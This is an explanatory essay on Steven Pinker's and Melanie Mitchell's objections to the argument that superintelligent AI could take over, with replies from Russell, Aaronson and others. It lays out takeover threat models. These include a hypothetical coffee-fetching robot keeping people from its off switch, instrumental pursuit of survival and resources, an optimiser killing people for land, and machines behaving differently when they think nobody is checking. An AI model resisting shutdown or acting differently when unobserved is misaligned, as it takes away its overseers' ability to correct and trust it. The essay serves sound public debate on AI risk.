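# Steven Pinker and Melanie Mitchell on whether superintelligent AI could take over

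## What do Pinker and Mitchell doubt, and what argument are they answering?

Computer scientists have worried almost since their field began that people might build a machine more intelligent than themselves and fail to control it. Alan Turing, who laid much of the field's groundwork, suggested that people might keep such machines under control by turning off the power at the right moments, but he did not sound very reassured. Today the worry is about takeover, in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system gains lasting control over people against their will. Those who fear takeover usually consider it an existential threat, meaning a danger that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

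The psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell are two of the best-known doubters of the claim that superintelligent AI could take over. Both think the fear of a takeover rests on a bad theory of intelligence. But they disagree about what a good theory would look like, and they contradict each other on one step of the argument.

### Who they are

Pinker, a professor at Harvard, made his name with books on language and the mind. *The Language Instinct* (1994) argues that children are born with a capacity for grammar. *How the Mind Works* (1997) defends the computational theory of mind, which holds that thinking is a kind of information processing, and describes the brain as a collection of specialised organs that evolved by natural selection to do it. He later turned to history. *Enlightenment Now* (2018) uses statistics to show that human lives have become longer,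 safer and richer, then responds to the pessimist's objection that some catastrophe, such as runaway AI, is about to undo this progress.

Mitchell works at the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre for complex systems in New Mexico. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she recalls reading Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* at college and pursuing Hofstadter until he took her on as a student. Together they built Copycat, a program that solved small analogy puzzles such as "If *abc* changes to *abd*, what should *ijk* change to?" Most people answer *ijl* at once, but writing a program that could work out why was complicated. Her later research covered genetic algorithms (programs that improve by a sort of artificial selection) and cellular automata, and in 2019 she published *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*.

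Pinker and Mitchell raise objections that reflect their fields. Pinker, a psychologist, asks where a machine would get its motives. Mitchell, a computer scientist, asks whether anyone understands general intelligence well enough to say what more of it would be like.

### The argument for takeover

The fullest versions of the argument come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Human Compatible* (2019). Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Mitchell quotes this definition in *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’*, her newspaper essay against the two men. A superintelligence would be more capable than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a machine with the breadth of human mental abilities. Definitions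 of AGI vary, and Pinker calls the concept "barely coherent" in *We’re told to fear robots*, a Popular Science extract from his book.

With those terms in hand, the argument runs in five steps.

1. Machines may come to exceed us. No known law of nature puts the human brain at the limit of what matter can do. Some writers add an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in ability as an AI system improves itself again and again. Its other name is "foom", after the comic-book sound effect.
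2. Intelligence does not fix goals. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis: almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Russell's example is a self-driving car, which will not start refusing to visit addresses divisible by 17 just because it has become a better driver.
3. Most goals make survival and resources useful. Whatever a machine is for, it will probably do more of it if it stays switched on and has more energy, money and computing power. These are instrumental goals, things to pursue because they help with something else.
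4. Goals are hard to specify. Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people want, and people leave things out when they say what they want. Russell imagines a superintelligent climate controller with orders to bring carbon dioxide back to preindustrial levels. It settles on getting rid of the humans.
5. So a more capable machine with a slightly wrong goal could defeat us. Our attempts to correct it would stand in the way of its goal, and it would be better than we are at getting obstacles out of the way.

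Step 3 is the least intuitive, and Russell illustrates it in *Human Compatible* with a robot whose only job is to fetch coffee. The robot has no built-in fear of death, but it can't deliver the coffee if someone switches it off halfway to the café. If it is clever enough to work that out, it has a reason to keep people away from the switch.

For the same reason, Russell is impatient with the most common reply, that we could always pull the plug. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, he answers that a superintelligent machine would already have thought of that. He compares the plan to beating AlphaGo, the champion Go-playing program, by "just putting stones on the right squares".

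The five steps don't require malice, consciousness or anything like human ambition. Step 2 alone is not alarming, because if any goal can go with any level of intelligence, a superintelligence might have no goal except to be useful. The argument also needs step 3, on which machines with quite different goals would tend towards the same troublesome behaviour, and step 4, on which it is doubtful that the designers will have hit on one of the safe goals.

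The conclusion is only that a machine *could* defeat us. Others go further. Bostrom has called existential catastrophe "a plausible default outcome" of building a superintelligence. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at between one in five and one in three. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) sets those figures beside *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander helped to write and the AI Futures Project published as a forecast in April 2025. In the darker of its endings, a superintelligent AI waits until its makers believe they have solved alignment. It cures most diseases and ends poverty. Then it covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, finds the remaining people in its way, and in mid-2030 kills nearly all of them with biological weapons. Pinker quotes the passage as an absurdity, but it is also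 a fair picture of step 3, since the machine kills people because it wants the land, not because it hates them.

*AI 2027* adds a timetable to the five steps. The philosopher Williams (2026) reports in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that many people in AI safety now believe that AI systems will do most of the work of building better AI systems within a few years, that superintelligence will quickly follow, and that it will transform the world very soon after it arrives. Someone could reject all three claims and still accept the takeover argument, but think the danger is a century away. Much of the quarrel with Pinker and Mitchell mixes the question of whether AI could take over with the question of how soon, and Mitchell herself answers both at once.

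### Which steps each of them denies

An argument like this depends on every step, so a doubter has to refute only one. But showing that a step is doubtful is only a reason to think the risk is smaller, and how much to worry about a smaller risk is a separate question.

Pinker objects most strongly to steps 1 and 3. On step 1, he denies that intelligence is a single quantity that mice have a little of, people have more of, and some future computer will have a vast amount of. He thinks of it as "a contraption of gadgets", each good for some problems and useless for others, so a machine that "exceeds human intelligence" is too poorly defined to fear. On step 3, he denies that intelligence brings a wish to dominate. People often want power because they descend from creatures that competed for it, he argues, and a machine designed by engineers has no such ancestry. He also objects to steps 4 and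 5. He finds it incredible that anyone would hand a machine control of the world without testing it first, or that a machine brilliant enough to take the world apart would misunderstand a simple request.

Pinker does not dispute step 2. "Being smart is not the same as wanting something," he writes in the Popular Science extract, and goals are "extraneous to the intelligence". This is very nearly Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, but Pinker uses it for the opposite purpose. Since goals are separate from intelligence, Bostrom concludes that a brilliant machine might have a terrible one, while Pinker concludes that there is no reason to expect the particular goal of conquest. Both inferences are sound as far as they go. The two disagree over whether conquest has to be a goal from the outset or can arise later as a means to some other goal, as with the coffee robot and its off-switch.

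Mitchell rejects step 2 itself. In her 2019 essay she argues that human intelligence is a "strongly integrated system" whose emotions, desires and sense of self can't be separated from its reasoning. If engineers ever build a generally intelligent machine, she expects its objectives to develop along with the rest of its mind, through living in human society. The common sense and values "without which general intelligence cannot exist" would then constrain how it pursued those objectives. On this view Russell's climate controller could not exist, because a machine intelligent enough to outmanoeuvre the human race would also have the sense to see that nobody wanted the human race gone.

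Mitchell's last clause is a claim about necessity, so it conflicts with Bostrom's claim that the combination is possible in principle. It also conflicts with Pinker's view, and a reader can't accept both of them on this step. Pinker treats motives as an optional extra that designers can leave out, which is wrong if thinking and wanting are as entangled as Mitchell says. But if they are as separate as he says, a machine could be generally intelligent without having any human values, and Mitchell's reassurance fails.

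Mitchell also disputed the timing. She wrote in 2019 that general AI would take "many decades, if not centuries". She has since told Quanta Magazine that she "never would've dreamed" of what companies have achieved by training models on enormous amounts of human text and images. Her point about common sense and values could still be right even if her timing was badly wrong.

By 2026 Mitchell had a further argument, closer to Pinker's. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, she writes that a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and its rivals, has "no self-generated desires or motivations". This is a narrower answer to the takeover argument than her 2019 claim, because it concerns only the models companies now build, while the earlier claim was about any general intelligence. Russell's robot also had no desires of its own, since it was acting on someone's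 request for coffee.

### What neither of them denies

Pinker and Mitchell both think AI can do harm. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, his reply to a challenge from Alexander, Pinker (2026) stands by the word "preposterous" only for "most of the doomer scenarios", and the letter ran under a line that begins "The dangers of AI are real". In 2018 he was already writing about workers who lose their jobs to automation, and he described AI as a technology that engineers have to test and keep adjusting for safety. Mitchell's list of harms is longer and more concrete. In The Yale Review she describes chatbots that invent books and confidently summarise them, safeguards that a cleverly worded prompt can defeat, and the thousands of workers, many in poor countries, who sift through horrific material to make the chatbots better behaved. She objects that these systems are unreliable and that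 people trust them anyway.

Neither Pinker nor Mitchell holds that a machine could never think. The philosopher John Searle did argue something similar, that running a program can never be enough for understanding. Pinker would have trouble agreeing, because he has spent his career defending the idea that thinking *is* computation. Mitchell ends her 2019 essay by hoping that "our future thinking computers" will help people understand thought.

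Neither Pinker nor Mitchell claims a proof. Pinker grants in the Popular Science extract that no one can promise a cataclysm will never happen. Mitchell says "I can't prove it, but I believe" that general intelligence can't shed its human-looking shortcomings, which is her central thesis. These are judgements about what is plausible, and new evidence about machines can count for or against them.

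### The main texts and exchanges

- February 2018: Pinker publishes *Enlightenment Now*.
- January 2019: Pinker answers an attack on the book in the magazine Salon by Phil Torres, now Émile Torres. The dispute, which Why Evolution Is True's *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019) covers, is mostly about whether he quoted people fairly, and partly about AI.
- October 2019: Russell's *Human Compatible* and Mitchell's *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* come out in the same month. In an article drawn from his book, Russell replies to Pinker by name.
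- November 2019: Mitchell answers Russell and Bostrom in the New York Times.
- 2022: Pinker and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argue about whether bigger language models are more intelligent ones. Alexander takes part as well.
- June 2023: Mitchell speaks against the claim that AI poses an existential threat at the Munk Debate in Toronto.
- June 2026: Mitchell publishes "Jagged Intelligence".
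- September 2026: Alexander challenges Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declines, on the ground that such debates are a spectator sport, and sets out his arguments in an open letter instead.
- October 2026: Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies point by point, and adds that what he would really enjoy is reading Pinker's words back to him on a stage.
- November 2026: Pinker responds at length in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*

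## Would a more intelligent machine want power, or disastrously misread its orders?

In the "Existential Threats" chapter of *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker responds to two warnings about AI. The first is that a machine that becomes smarter than its makers will set out to rule them. The second is that a machine with no such ambition will be given a careless goal and follow it literally, whatever the damage. Either of his answers could be right even if the other were wrong.

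### Wanting and thinking

Pinker argues that people who fear conquest by AI confuse thinking with wanting. The two go together in humans, he says, only because our ancestors had to compete. In the Popular Science extract, he attributes the wanting to "a circuit in the limbic brain of a certain species of primate", and he compares the fear of AI to a fear that jet planes will start carrying off our cattle because they have surpassed eagles at flying.

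An engineered machine could be intelligent and still want something quite different from power. Pinker's example is the shmoo, a blobby creature from Al Capp's comic strip *Li'l Abner*, which uses its considerable ingenuity to barbecue itself for hungry humans.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis also allows for shmoos, so the dispute is about instrumental goals. A shmoo that wants to feed people and can plan ahead has a reason to stay in good condition until it is eaten, to make more shmoos, and to get around any health inspector who tries to ban shmoo meat. None of this requires a limbic system. AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell’s description of AI risk* quotes Russell as saying that a capable machine will seek survival and resources "not for their own sake, but to succeed in its assigned task".

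Pinker had heard this before his book came out. In October 2017, he sat on a panel in Brussels with the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who explained the difference between final and instrumental goals. Häggström (2019), in *Steven Pinker misleads systematically about existential risk*, recalls that Pinker then made the mistake Häggström had just tried to prevent. In the extract, published a few months later, Pinker still discusses the desire for power only as a quirk of evolved brains.

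Pinker addressed the point directly in June 2020, in a podcast conversation with Russell, Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020). He said that having intelligence does not imply having certain goals, guessed that Russell would agree, and credited the idea to the philosopher David Hume. Russell had used Hume to make the same point the year before. But Pinker called it fallacious to infer that an intelligent machine must protect itself. He said that his iPhone does nothing to stop him from dropping it in a toilet, and that nobody would buy a phone that whined and refused to work as its battery ran down. He added that a honeybee dies when it stings because it evolved to serve the colony.

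The phone is a weak example because it doesn't plan towards a goal, so it has no use for a subgoal. The bee is a better example, but it supports Russell's argument as much as Pinker's, because a bee that sacrifices its life when that benefits the colony is treating survival as a means. The bee does refute the idea that any intelligent agent has to preserve itself at all costs, so an intelligent machine could be willing to let people switch it off.

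Russell has proposed one. In Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016), he describes a robot that wants to satisfy human values but isn't sure what they are. If someone reaches for the off switch, the robot can infer that it was about to do something wrong, so it has a reason to leave the switch alone. Russell therefore thinks something like a shmoo is possible, but he doesn't think engineers will get one by leaving out the lust for power. They would have to give up their usual method of giving the machine a fixed objective. He warned Pinker that even the new design could fail, because people's preferences change and a machine might find it easier to alter them than to satisfy them.

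Pinker's remark about phone buyers is also weaker than it seems. The customer who returns a whining phone may pay a lot for an assistant that keeps going when it meets an obstacle, and an off switch can be such an obstacle.

Pinker also drew reassurance from moral philosophy. He said that reason alone doesn't supply moral goals, but that creatures who have to persuade each other get pushed towards fairness. I can't expect you to accept that only my interests count, since you could say the same about yours. This is a good argument for beings who depend on one another, but it is much weaker for the kind of machine people worry about, which needs nothing from us.

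### The genie and the dam

The other story is about wishes that go wrong, as when King Midas asks for everything he touches to become gold. In the modern versions Pinker collects, an AI that controls the water level behind a dam floods a town, one told to maximise happiness puts everybody on a dopamine drip, and one that makes paperclips turns all the matter it can reach, including us, into paperclips.

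Pinker thinks these stories contradict themselves because they require designers who are both geniuses and fools, and a machine that can rewire a brain but can't work out what its owner meant. He says a robot would hear "Kill the light" and shoot the lamp only in a television comedy.

Pinker has turned out to be largely right about comprehension. The language models of 2026 are good at working out what a loosely worded request means. But the danger doesn't depend on a misunderstanding. A tax lawyer who finds a loophole usually knows exactly what the legislators intended, and knowing it helps her find the gap. Russell made a similar point in 2019 against the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had argued, much as Pinker does, that a machine clever enough to subvert society would have to understand the trouble it was causing. Russell replied that perhaps it would, but if nothing in its objective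 refers to that trouble, the trouble is "none of its concern". Getting a machine to act on what people want is therefore a separate engineering problem from getting it to understand what they want.

Pinker answers that the ability to choose the action that best satisfies conflicting goals is not an extra that engineers might forget to install, because "it *is* intelligence". By his argument, a machine that drowned a town to maintain a reservoir's water level would be stupid, rather than brilliant with a bad goal.

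This fits badly with the argument about the shmoos. If goals are separate from intelligence, then intelligence alone won't give the dam controller the goal of protecting the townspeople. Perhaps Pinker means only that an intelligent machine is good at balancing whatever goals it has. That is consistent with separating goals from intelligence, but it doesn't help the town. A controller could balance water level, electricity and maintenance costs very well and still flood the valley if nobody had told it to value the people there. Or perhaps he means that an intelligent machine would take *our* goals into account. That would save the town, but only if intelligence brings a motive with it, which he denied when the motive was conquest. Pinker can't make this argument without contradicting himself, though Mitchell can, because she thinks goals develop together with common sense.

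Pinker makes a stronger point when he says that nobody builds machines with a single goal. A car has brakes, a muffler and a catalytic converter as well as an engine. Even his Cuisinart has a safety guard, he wrote in the letter published by Why Evolution Is True. Russell called the number of goals "a complete red herring". A machine's goals, however many it has, combine into one ranking of possible futures, and the trouble comes from whatever that ranking leaves out.

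Russell (2014), *Of myths and moonshine*, gives the mathematical version. If a system optimises a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the rest to extreme values. For instance, suppose a controller splits 100 units of water between a turbine, which gets *x*, and a town, which gets *y*. If the objective counts only electricity, and more water makes more electricity, the best plan is *x* = 100 and *y* = 0. The town gets nothing because the objective leaves it out. An engineer can add a term for the town, but then the fish downstream might get no water. Russell told Pinker that a list of a thousand terms would probably leave out a million more. Nobody listing human values thinks to include the colour of the sky, for example, but many people would mind if it turned orange with pink stripes.

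The word "often" matters because an optimiser would change the sky only if doing so got it more of something on its list. The harm from the omissions also depends on what the machine is able to do. A thermostat leaves out nearly everything people value, but it does no harm because it can do so little. Pinker can therefore accept the algebra and still doubt that anyone would put a powerful optimiser in charge of much. He more or less does this in the conversation, granting that a super-optimiser with one goal would be a menace but saying that no one would empower it.

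Russell replied with a story about Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook. LeCun had told him there was no real risk, because only a very foolish person would give a powerful system the wrong goal and then release it worldwide. Russell asked whether he meant something like maximising clicks. LeCun said Facebook had stopped doing that years ago because it was "the incorrect objective." So a sophisticated company had made the mistake LeCun expected only from a very foolish person, but it had also noticed and changed course, which is roughly what Pinker expects engineers to do.

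Russell also borrowed a larger example from the inventor Danny Hillis, who suggests thinking of the fossil fuel industry as an algorithm for maximising profit. People have long understood what the industry does to the climate, but it has outmanoeuvred them anyway. Pinker's simpler explanation was that people like energy and nobody has had to pay for the damage. That is surely part of the reason, but damage that nobody has to pay for is a variable missing from the industry's objective, so his explanation is hard to tell apart from Russell's.

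### Brakes, bridges and tests

Pinker's confidence ultimately rests on engineering. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), he notes that death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 per cent from their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century. Governments and engineers studied the accidents and changed the machines and the rules. He expects the people who build AI to do the same.

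Russell also wants a culture of safety, but he thinks Pinker has misunderstood how one works. People in such a culture point out how a thing might fail and then find ways to prevent it. A nuclear engineer, for example, asks what would happen if the molten sodium in one set of pipes met the water in another, and asking this doesn't mean she opposes nuclear power. Because a culture of safety depends on discussing possible failures, Russell thinks it is no reason to avoid discussing how AI might fail.

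He also doubts that testing can go far enough. Intel tested its Pentium chip on billions of calculations and still shipped it with a fault in its arithmetic. Testing a machine more capable than people would be much harder, because the testers would have to simulate the world and all the ways the machine might use it.

In one of his best responses in the conversation, Pinker argued that if the world is too chaotic for testers to foresee what a machine will do, it is also too chaotic for the machine to foresee what people will do. The same unpredictability that rules out a perfect test would then rule out the flawless schemer of the takeover stories. I think he is right about the schemer, but Russell's worry doesn't depend on one. Testers have to find every serious fault, because a single one they miss may be enough to do the damage. And a machine that wanted to outwit people would only have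 to predict the world better than they do.

Pinker agreed that we should "test the living daylights" out of any system before giving it control over anything. This is good advice, but it assumes that the system can't do much damage during the test and will behave the same way afterward. Engineers can expect a car to crumple the same way in a crash test as in a real crash, because the car can't tell the difference. With a machine clever enough to tell, they would also have to find out how it behaves when it thinks nobody is checking.

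Pinker's accident figures are also limited because cars became safer after engineers studied many crashes, each of which left nearly everybody else alive to learn from it. After a takeover, people would have no chance to build a safer system. This matters less if smaller failures come first, as Russell expects they probably would. He told Pinker that he didn't find it "particularly plausible" that superintelligent AI would destroy us, partly because those failures would serve as early warnings. He thought people would probably put strong restrictions on further development if they couldn't fix the problem.

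By the end, Pinker and Russell were closer in their predictions than their reputations suggest. Pinker conceded that he might have overestimated the common sense of the AI community. Russell compared the future to tomorrow's weather, which both of them expected to be sunny, and said that "we disagree on how to make sure that it’s sunny".

### Did Pinker misrepresent the other side?

Torres (2019), in *Steven Pinker's fake enlightenment*, accuses Pinker of misusing quotations and attacking positions that nobody holds. The most serious charge is that Pinker misrepresented Russell, whom he listed in the book among the AI experts "who are publicly skeptical" that advanced AI threatens an existential catastrophe. Torres compares this to calling Darwin a creationist, and Russell told Torres that the characterisation was incorrect.

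The record supports Torres. Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015) reports that Russell drafted, and was the first to sign, an open letter calling for research to keep AI beneficial. In the interview, he explained the paperclip problem and called value alignment the most convincing argument for concern. A year later, in Scientific American, he warned of a "global chess match" against superintelligent machines whose objectives conflict with ours, and said the problem should not be dismissed out of hand.

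Pinker replied that Russell had also written of "reasons for optimism" and listed five ways in which people would manage the risks. Russell is often optimistic, and in the Scientific American piece he calls the safety problem feasible to solve, though not easy. But believing that people can manage a risk does not make him a sceptic about whether the risk exists.

The case against Pinker's other quotations is weaker. He quotes Eric Zencey, whom he wrongly calls an engineer, on the "seduction in apocalyptic thinking". Zencey, a political economist who did fear ecological catastrophe, told Torres that the quotation was accurate but "taken completely out of context". Torres goes further and says that it now means the opposite of what Zencey intended. That seems too strong, because Zencey had also told Pinker that he was cautioning against the seductiveness of such thinking. Zencey added that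 "that doesn't make it wrong", but Pinker never claimed that it did. Pinker also takes the line "humanity is screwed" from a book review about nuclear weapons and uses it to introduce fatalism about catastrophes in general. He told Why Evolution Is True that he used the quotations as "apt sayings", not to attribute positions. This is a fair defence of the Zencey quotation and a weaker one of the nuclear quotation. It doesn't cover Russell, because listing someone as a sceptic attributes a position to them.

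Torres had already published a much longer attack, *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker’s Chapter “Existential Threats”*, which goes through part of the chapter almost sentence by sentence. One of its complaints bears on testing and repair. Pinker treats the Y2K bug, the fear that computers would fail when the year 2000 arrived, as a false alarm. Torres notes that the newspaper article Pinker cites says much of the alarm was overblown but that there were also "legitimate concerns". Programmers spent about $100 billion on the problem, and it is hard to know how bad things would have been if they hadn't fixed it. However, many countries and small businesses made no preparations and came to no harm, which gives Pinker's view some support.

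Pinker can say that he didn't invent the examples that have been called straw men. The AI that gives people tumours in order to study cancer came from Russell's own book. Russell answers that such cases are thought experiments, meant to show that an innocent-sounding goal can have terrible solutions, and that nobody offers them as forecasts. Pinker can fairly say that a thought experiment doesn't show that a danger is likely, but he has less reason to dismiss the whole worry because he finds the imagined machine silly.

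Pinker was wrong when he wrote in 2018 that, "as far as I know", there were no projects to build an AGI, partly because it would be "commercially dubious". Torres counts at least 45, including one at Harvard, where Pinker teaches. Pinker limited the claim to what he knew, but a reader would take it as a fact about the world, and his published reply to Torres doesn't mention the claim. The error matters because Pinker's advice about a malevolent, all-powerful computer was "Don't build one", which is easier to follow if nobody is trying to build anything of the kind and nobody would pay for it. By 2026 several of the world's richest companies were openly pursuing AGI.

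## Can intelligence grow far beyond the human level as a single quantity?

Pinker and Mitchell both deny that intelligence is a single quantity that can be increased far beyond the human level. The takeover argument needs a machine that outclasses people, which is easy to picture as a machine with much more of whatever clever people have. Pinker defended his denial in 2022, when he and Scott Aaronson argued about what would happen if companies kept making bigger versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time.

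### Einstein at a thousand times the speed

*Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022) presents Pinker's essay alongside Aaronson's response. Pinker defines intelligence as "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment". In his example, a basketball play that is smart for a team trying to win is stupid for a team trying to lose, and a play that works under professional rules may fail under college rules. He sees no reason to care whether the best self-driving car is also a good babysitter. He concludes that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and that the future will bring no superintelligence, "just better and better gadgets".

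Andrew Gauthier, one of Aaronson's readers, objected that although the best strategy changes with the rules, the same player can learn both sets of rules and also drive a car. Pinker's definition helps us judge a plan, but it doesn't settle whether one system could make good plans for a great many goals, which is roughly what people mean by general intelligence.

Aaronson admitted that he had no principled definition of superintelligence either, so he gave the example of a computer that simulates Einstein's brain, neuron by neuron, a thousand times faster than the original. It would do a year of Einstein's work in about nine hours, and get through the decade between special and general relativity in about four days. If simulations of John von Neumann, Jane Austen and Pinker himself were added, and they could all talk to one another, they would soon be doing most of the important thinking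 on Earth. Pinker can't easily call this impossible in principle, because he believes that thinking is computation.

Pinker replied that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein". Einstein resisted quantum mechanics and thought that only a world government could save humanity, and thinking faster would only have brought him to those views sooner. That is fair, but a machine that was brilliant only at physics, and a thousand times faster than any physicist, would still be very strange.

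Pinker also argued that speed is of little use in a search that grows exponentially. Suppose each added bit of complexity doubles the number of candidate theories. A machine that runs a thousand times faster can then search only about ten bits further, because 2¹⁰ is about 1,000. If the slower machine can check every theory of up to 40 bits in a lifetime, the faster one can check those of up to 50, and neither will find a theory 500 bits long.

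Aaronson called this a "switcheroo". Einstein didn't find relativity by trying every theory in turn, and Aaronson's simulation has, by assumption, all of Einstein's talent for shortcuts before it is sped up. It can therefore discover in four days whatever Einstein could discover in ten years, however large the space of theories. The computer scientist Ernest Davis replied that a mediocre physicist of 1910, sped up a thousandfold, would probably have written thousands of mediocre papers. He also doubted that anyone could say how much more a faster Einstein would have found after general relativity. Aaronson accepted that the answer might be "not much", but he thought this was a radical claim that shouldn't be the default.

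Pinker's best reply was that faster thinking doesn't shorten experiments such as particle accelerator runs and clinical trials, so "speeding up scientists a thousandfold would not speed up science a thousandfold". If a ten-year project is half thinking and half waiting for results, the thinking shrinks from five years to less than two days, but the waiting still takes five years, so the project goes only about twice as fast. In general, if waiting takes up a fraction *w* of the time and thinking speeds up by a factor *s*, the whole project speeds up by a factor of 1/(*w* + (1 − *w*)/*s*), so when *w* is one half, even infinitely fast thinking only doubles the pace.

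The overall speed-up then depends on *w*, which is close to 1 in a trial of a slow-acting drug and close to 0 in pure mathematics. If *w* is one tenth, thinking a thousand times faster makes research almost ten times faster. Pure thought may have been able to achieve more in physics than Pinker suggests. Another reader, Mateus Araújo, argued that the theories Einstein needed for special relativity were in place by 1862, so a fast enough thinker could have worked it out 43 years earlier than he did. Good thinkers can also choose better experiments and run more of them at once. Pinker is right that the physical world limits how fast research can go, but science at twice or ten times its present pace would still be a great upheaval.

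Pinker makes a similar case against foom in his book. In the Popular Science extract, he quotes the computer scientist Ramez Naam, who imagines an AI that instantly designs a faster chip to run on but then has to get it manufactured. A chip factory needs a great deal of energy, materials from all over the world and extremely clean rooms, all of which take time. This is a good argument against an intelligence explosion that takes only days, but a weaker one against a slower explosion in which people build the factories because the machines are profitable. An AI system could also improve without a new factory by finding a better way to train on the chips it already has, though it would still have to wait for test runs.

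### Superman and the vacuum cleaner

Pinker defends research on IQ, which finds that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists call the common factor *g*. When the argument resumed the next month, the blogger Sarah Constantin asked why, if *g* measures something real, a machine couldn't have far more of it than any person.

In *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, which also includes a response from Aaronson, Pinker answers by comparing *g* to a consumer magazine's overall rating for cars. A car with a better engine often has a better sound system too, but the rating doesn't explain how engines work, and nobody could use it to design a "supervehicle". He also compares superintelligence to Superman's superpower. Anyone can list flight, X-ray vision and enormous strength, and would recognise a man who had them, but Pinker argues that no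 single physiology produces them all and that no amount of steroids would give them to an athlete. Existing machines that fly use different technologies from those that see X-rays.

Aaronson asked whether Pinker meant that superintelligence was incoherent, like a square circle, or coherent but impossible to build, like a perpetual motion machine. If Pinker meant that nobody could build it, Aaronson wanted to know what would prevent it. The human brain has to fit through the birth canal and run on very little energy, and it didn't evolve to do algebraic number theory, so Aaronson thought it would be odd if the brain were anywhere near the physical limit of intelligence.

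Pinker said he meant that the word corresponds to "no single actual phenomenon in the world". He added that engineers leave many possible things unbuilt because they are hard to make and hardly worth having, like the nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners people once predicted. He said driving had proved much harder to automate than he expected, and a machine that surpassed people at everything would have to solve a thousand such problems. Aaronson replied that a nineteenth-century sceptic could have said the same about the computer, asking why one device would play music, keep a calendar, do difficult sums and order dinner. He said the idea would still have been coherent, though the sceptic would have been right to expect a long wait.

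### Mitchell's indivisible mind

Mitchell also rejects the single scale, but for nearly the opposite reason. Pinker sees intelligence as a collection of separate gadgets that must be given goals from outside. In her 2019 op-ed, partly adapted from her book, Mitchell treats it as a whole whose parts can't be separated. She argues that our emotions, biases and sense of self, which may look like defects, may be what makes us general thinkers instead of "narrow savants". If so, nobody can simply "insert" a goal into a generally intelligent machine, and a superintelligence with our flexibility and none of our limits "may be a myth".

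Mitchell borrows an illustration from her former teacher Hofstadter, who once asked whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast and answered "perhaps not". He reasoned that our neurons do complex calculations, but we can't load a grocery bill into them to add it up. Mitchell expects that a thinking computer, like us, would be unable to consciously access its own fast arithmetic circuits.

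Language models partly support this. A model can get a long multiplication wrong while the chips it runs on perform trillions of multiplications correctly. But its makers can give it a calculator that returns the answer in a fraction of a second, so a mind that can use tools doesn't need direct access to its own circuits.

Mitchell conceded in 2019 that she couldn't prove her view. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) gives evidence for it in a list of four fallacies that make people overconfident about AI. People treat every narrow success as a step towards general intelligence, which the engineer Stuart Dreyfus likened to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. They assume that what is easy for us will be easy for machines. They use words like "reading" and "understanding" for programs that do something much more limited. And they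 think intelligence happens only in the brain. Mitchell counters this last idea with research on embodied cognition, which suggests that even abstract thought draws on the brain's systems for perception and movement.

This research is about human beings, whose brains evolved to run bodies, so it is weaker evidence about minds that came about in some other way. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a workshop report, summarises Mitchell's answer that it would be too hasty to treat these traits as quirks of our design, since any generally intelligent system might need them. But it would be just as hasty to assume that every such system does need them. Mitchell's wording had softened by then. In 2019 she wrote that general intelligence "cannot exist" without common sense and values, and in 2021 that it is "not at all clear" that such attributes can be separated.

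As with goals, Pinker and Mitchell can't both be wholly right about how anyone could build such a machine. If minds are collections of gadgets, engineers can build superhuman gadgets one at a time and, in principle, put many of them in the same machine, but this plan fails if a mind is an indivisible whole.

By 2024 Mitchell had moved a little towards the middle. In an essay on AGI for *Science*, Mitchell (2024) describes intelligence as a "complex integration of general and specialized capabilities", which nobody can turn up and down like a dial. She also doubts that a machine could improve itself without limit, because its intelligence probably wouldn't have "seamless access" to its own software, just as we can't easily re-engineer our brains. The comparison is imperfect because nobody has the source code for a brain, while an AI company keeps its training code in files that a model can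 read and edit. Knowing what to change is harder than getting access to those files.

### The kiwi problem

Mitchell's latest version of the argument is based on how machines fail. People who are good at one kind of problem are usually good at similar ones, but AI systems have what she and others call jagged intelligence, which means they can do excellent work on one problem and unexpectedly fail at a similar one. Her main example in The Yale Review is a word problem. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. How many kiwis does he have?

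In *GSM-Symbolic*, Apple researchers Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) took 100 questions from a popular set of primary-school maths problems, varied the names and numbers, and then added a clause that looked relevant but wasn't. The models' scores fell steeply. In one problem, someone picks 44, 58 and 88 kiwis, five of which are smaller than average. The total is 190, because the size of the kiwis doesn't affect the count, but two of the models subtracted the five and answered 185.

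| Model | Correct without the extra clause | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% |

The researchers suspected that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning. But the models were from 2024, and Mitchell was writing in June 2026.

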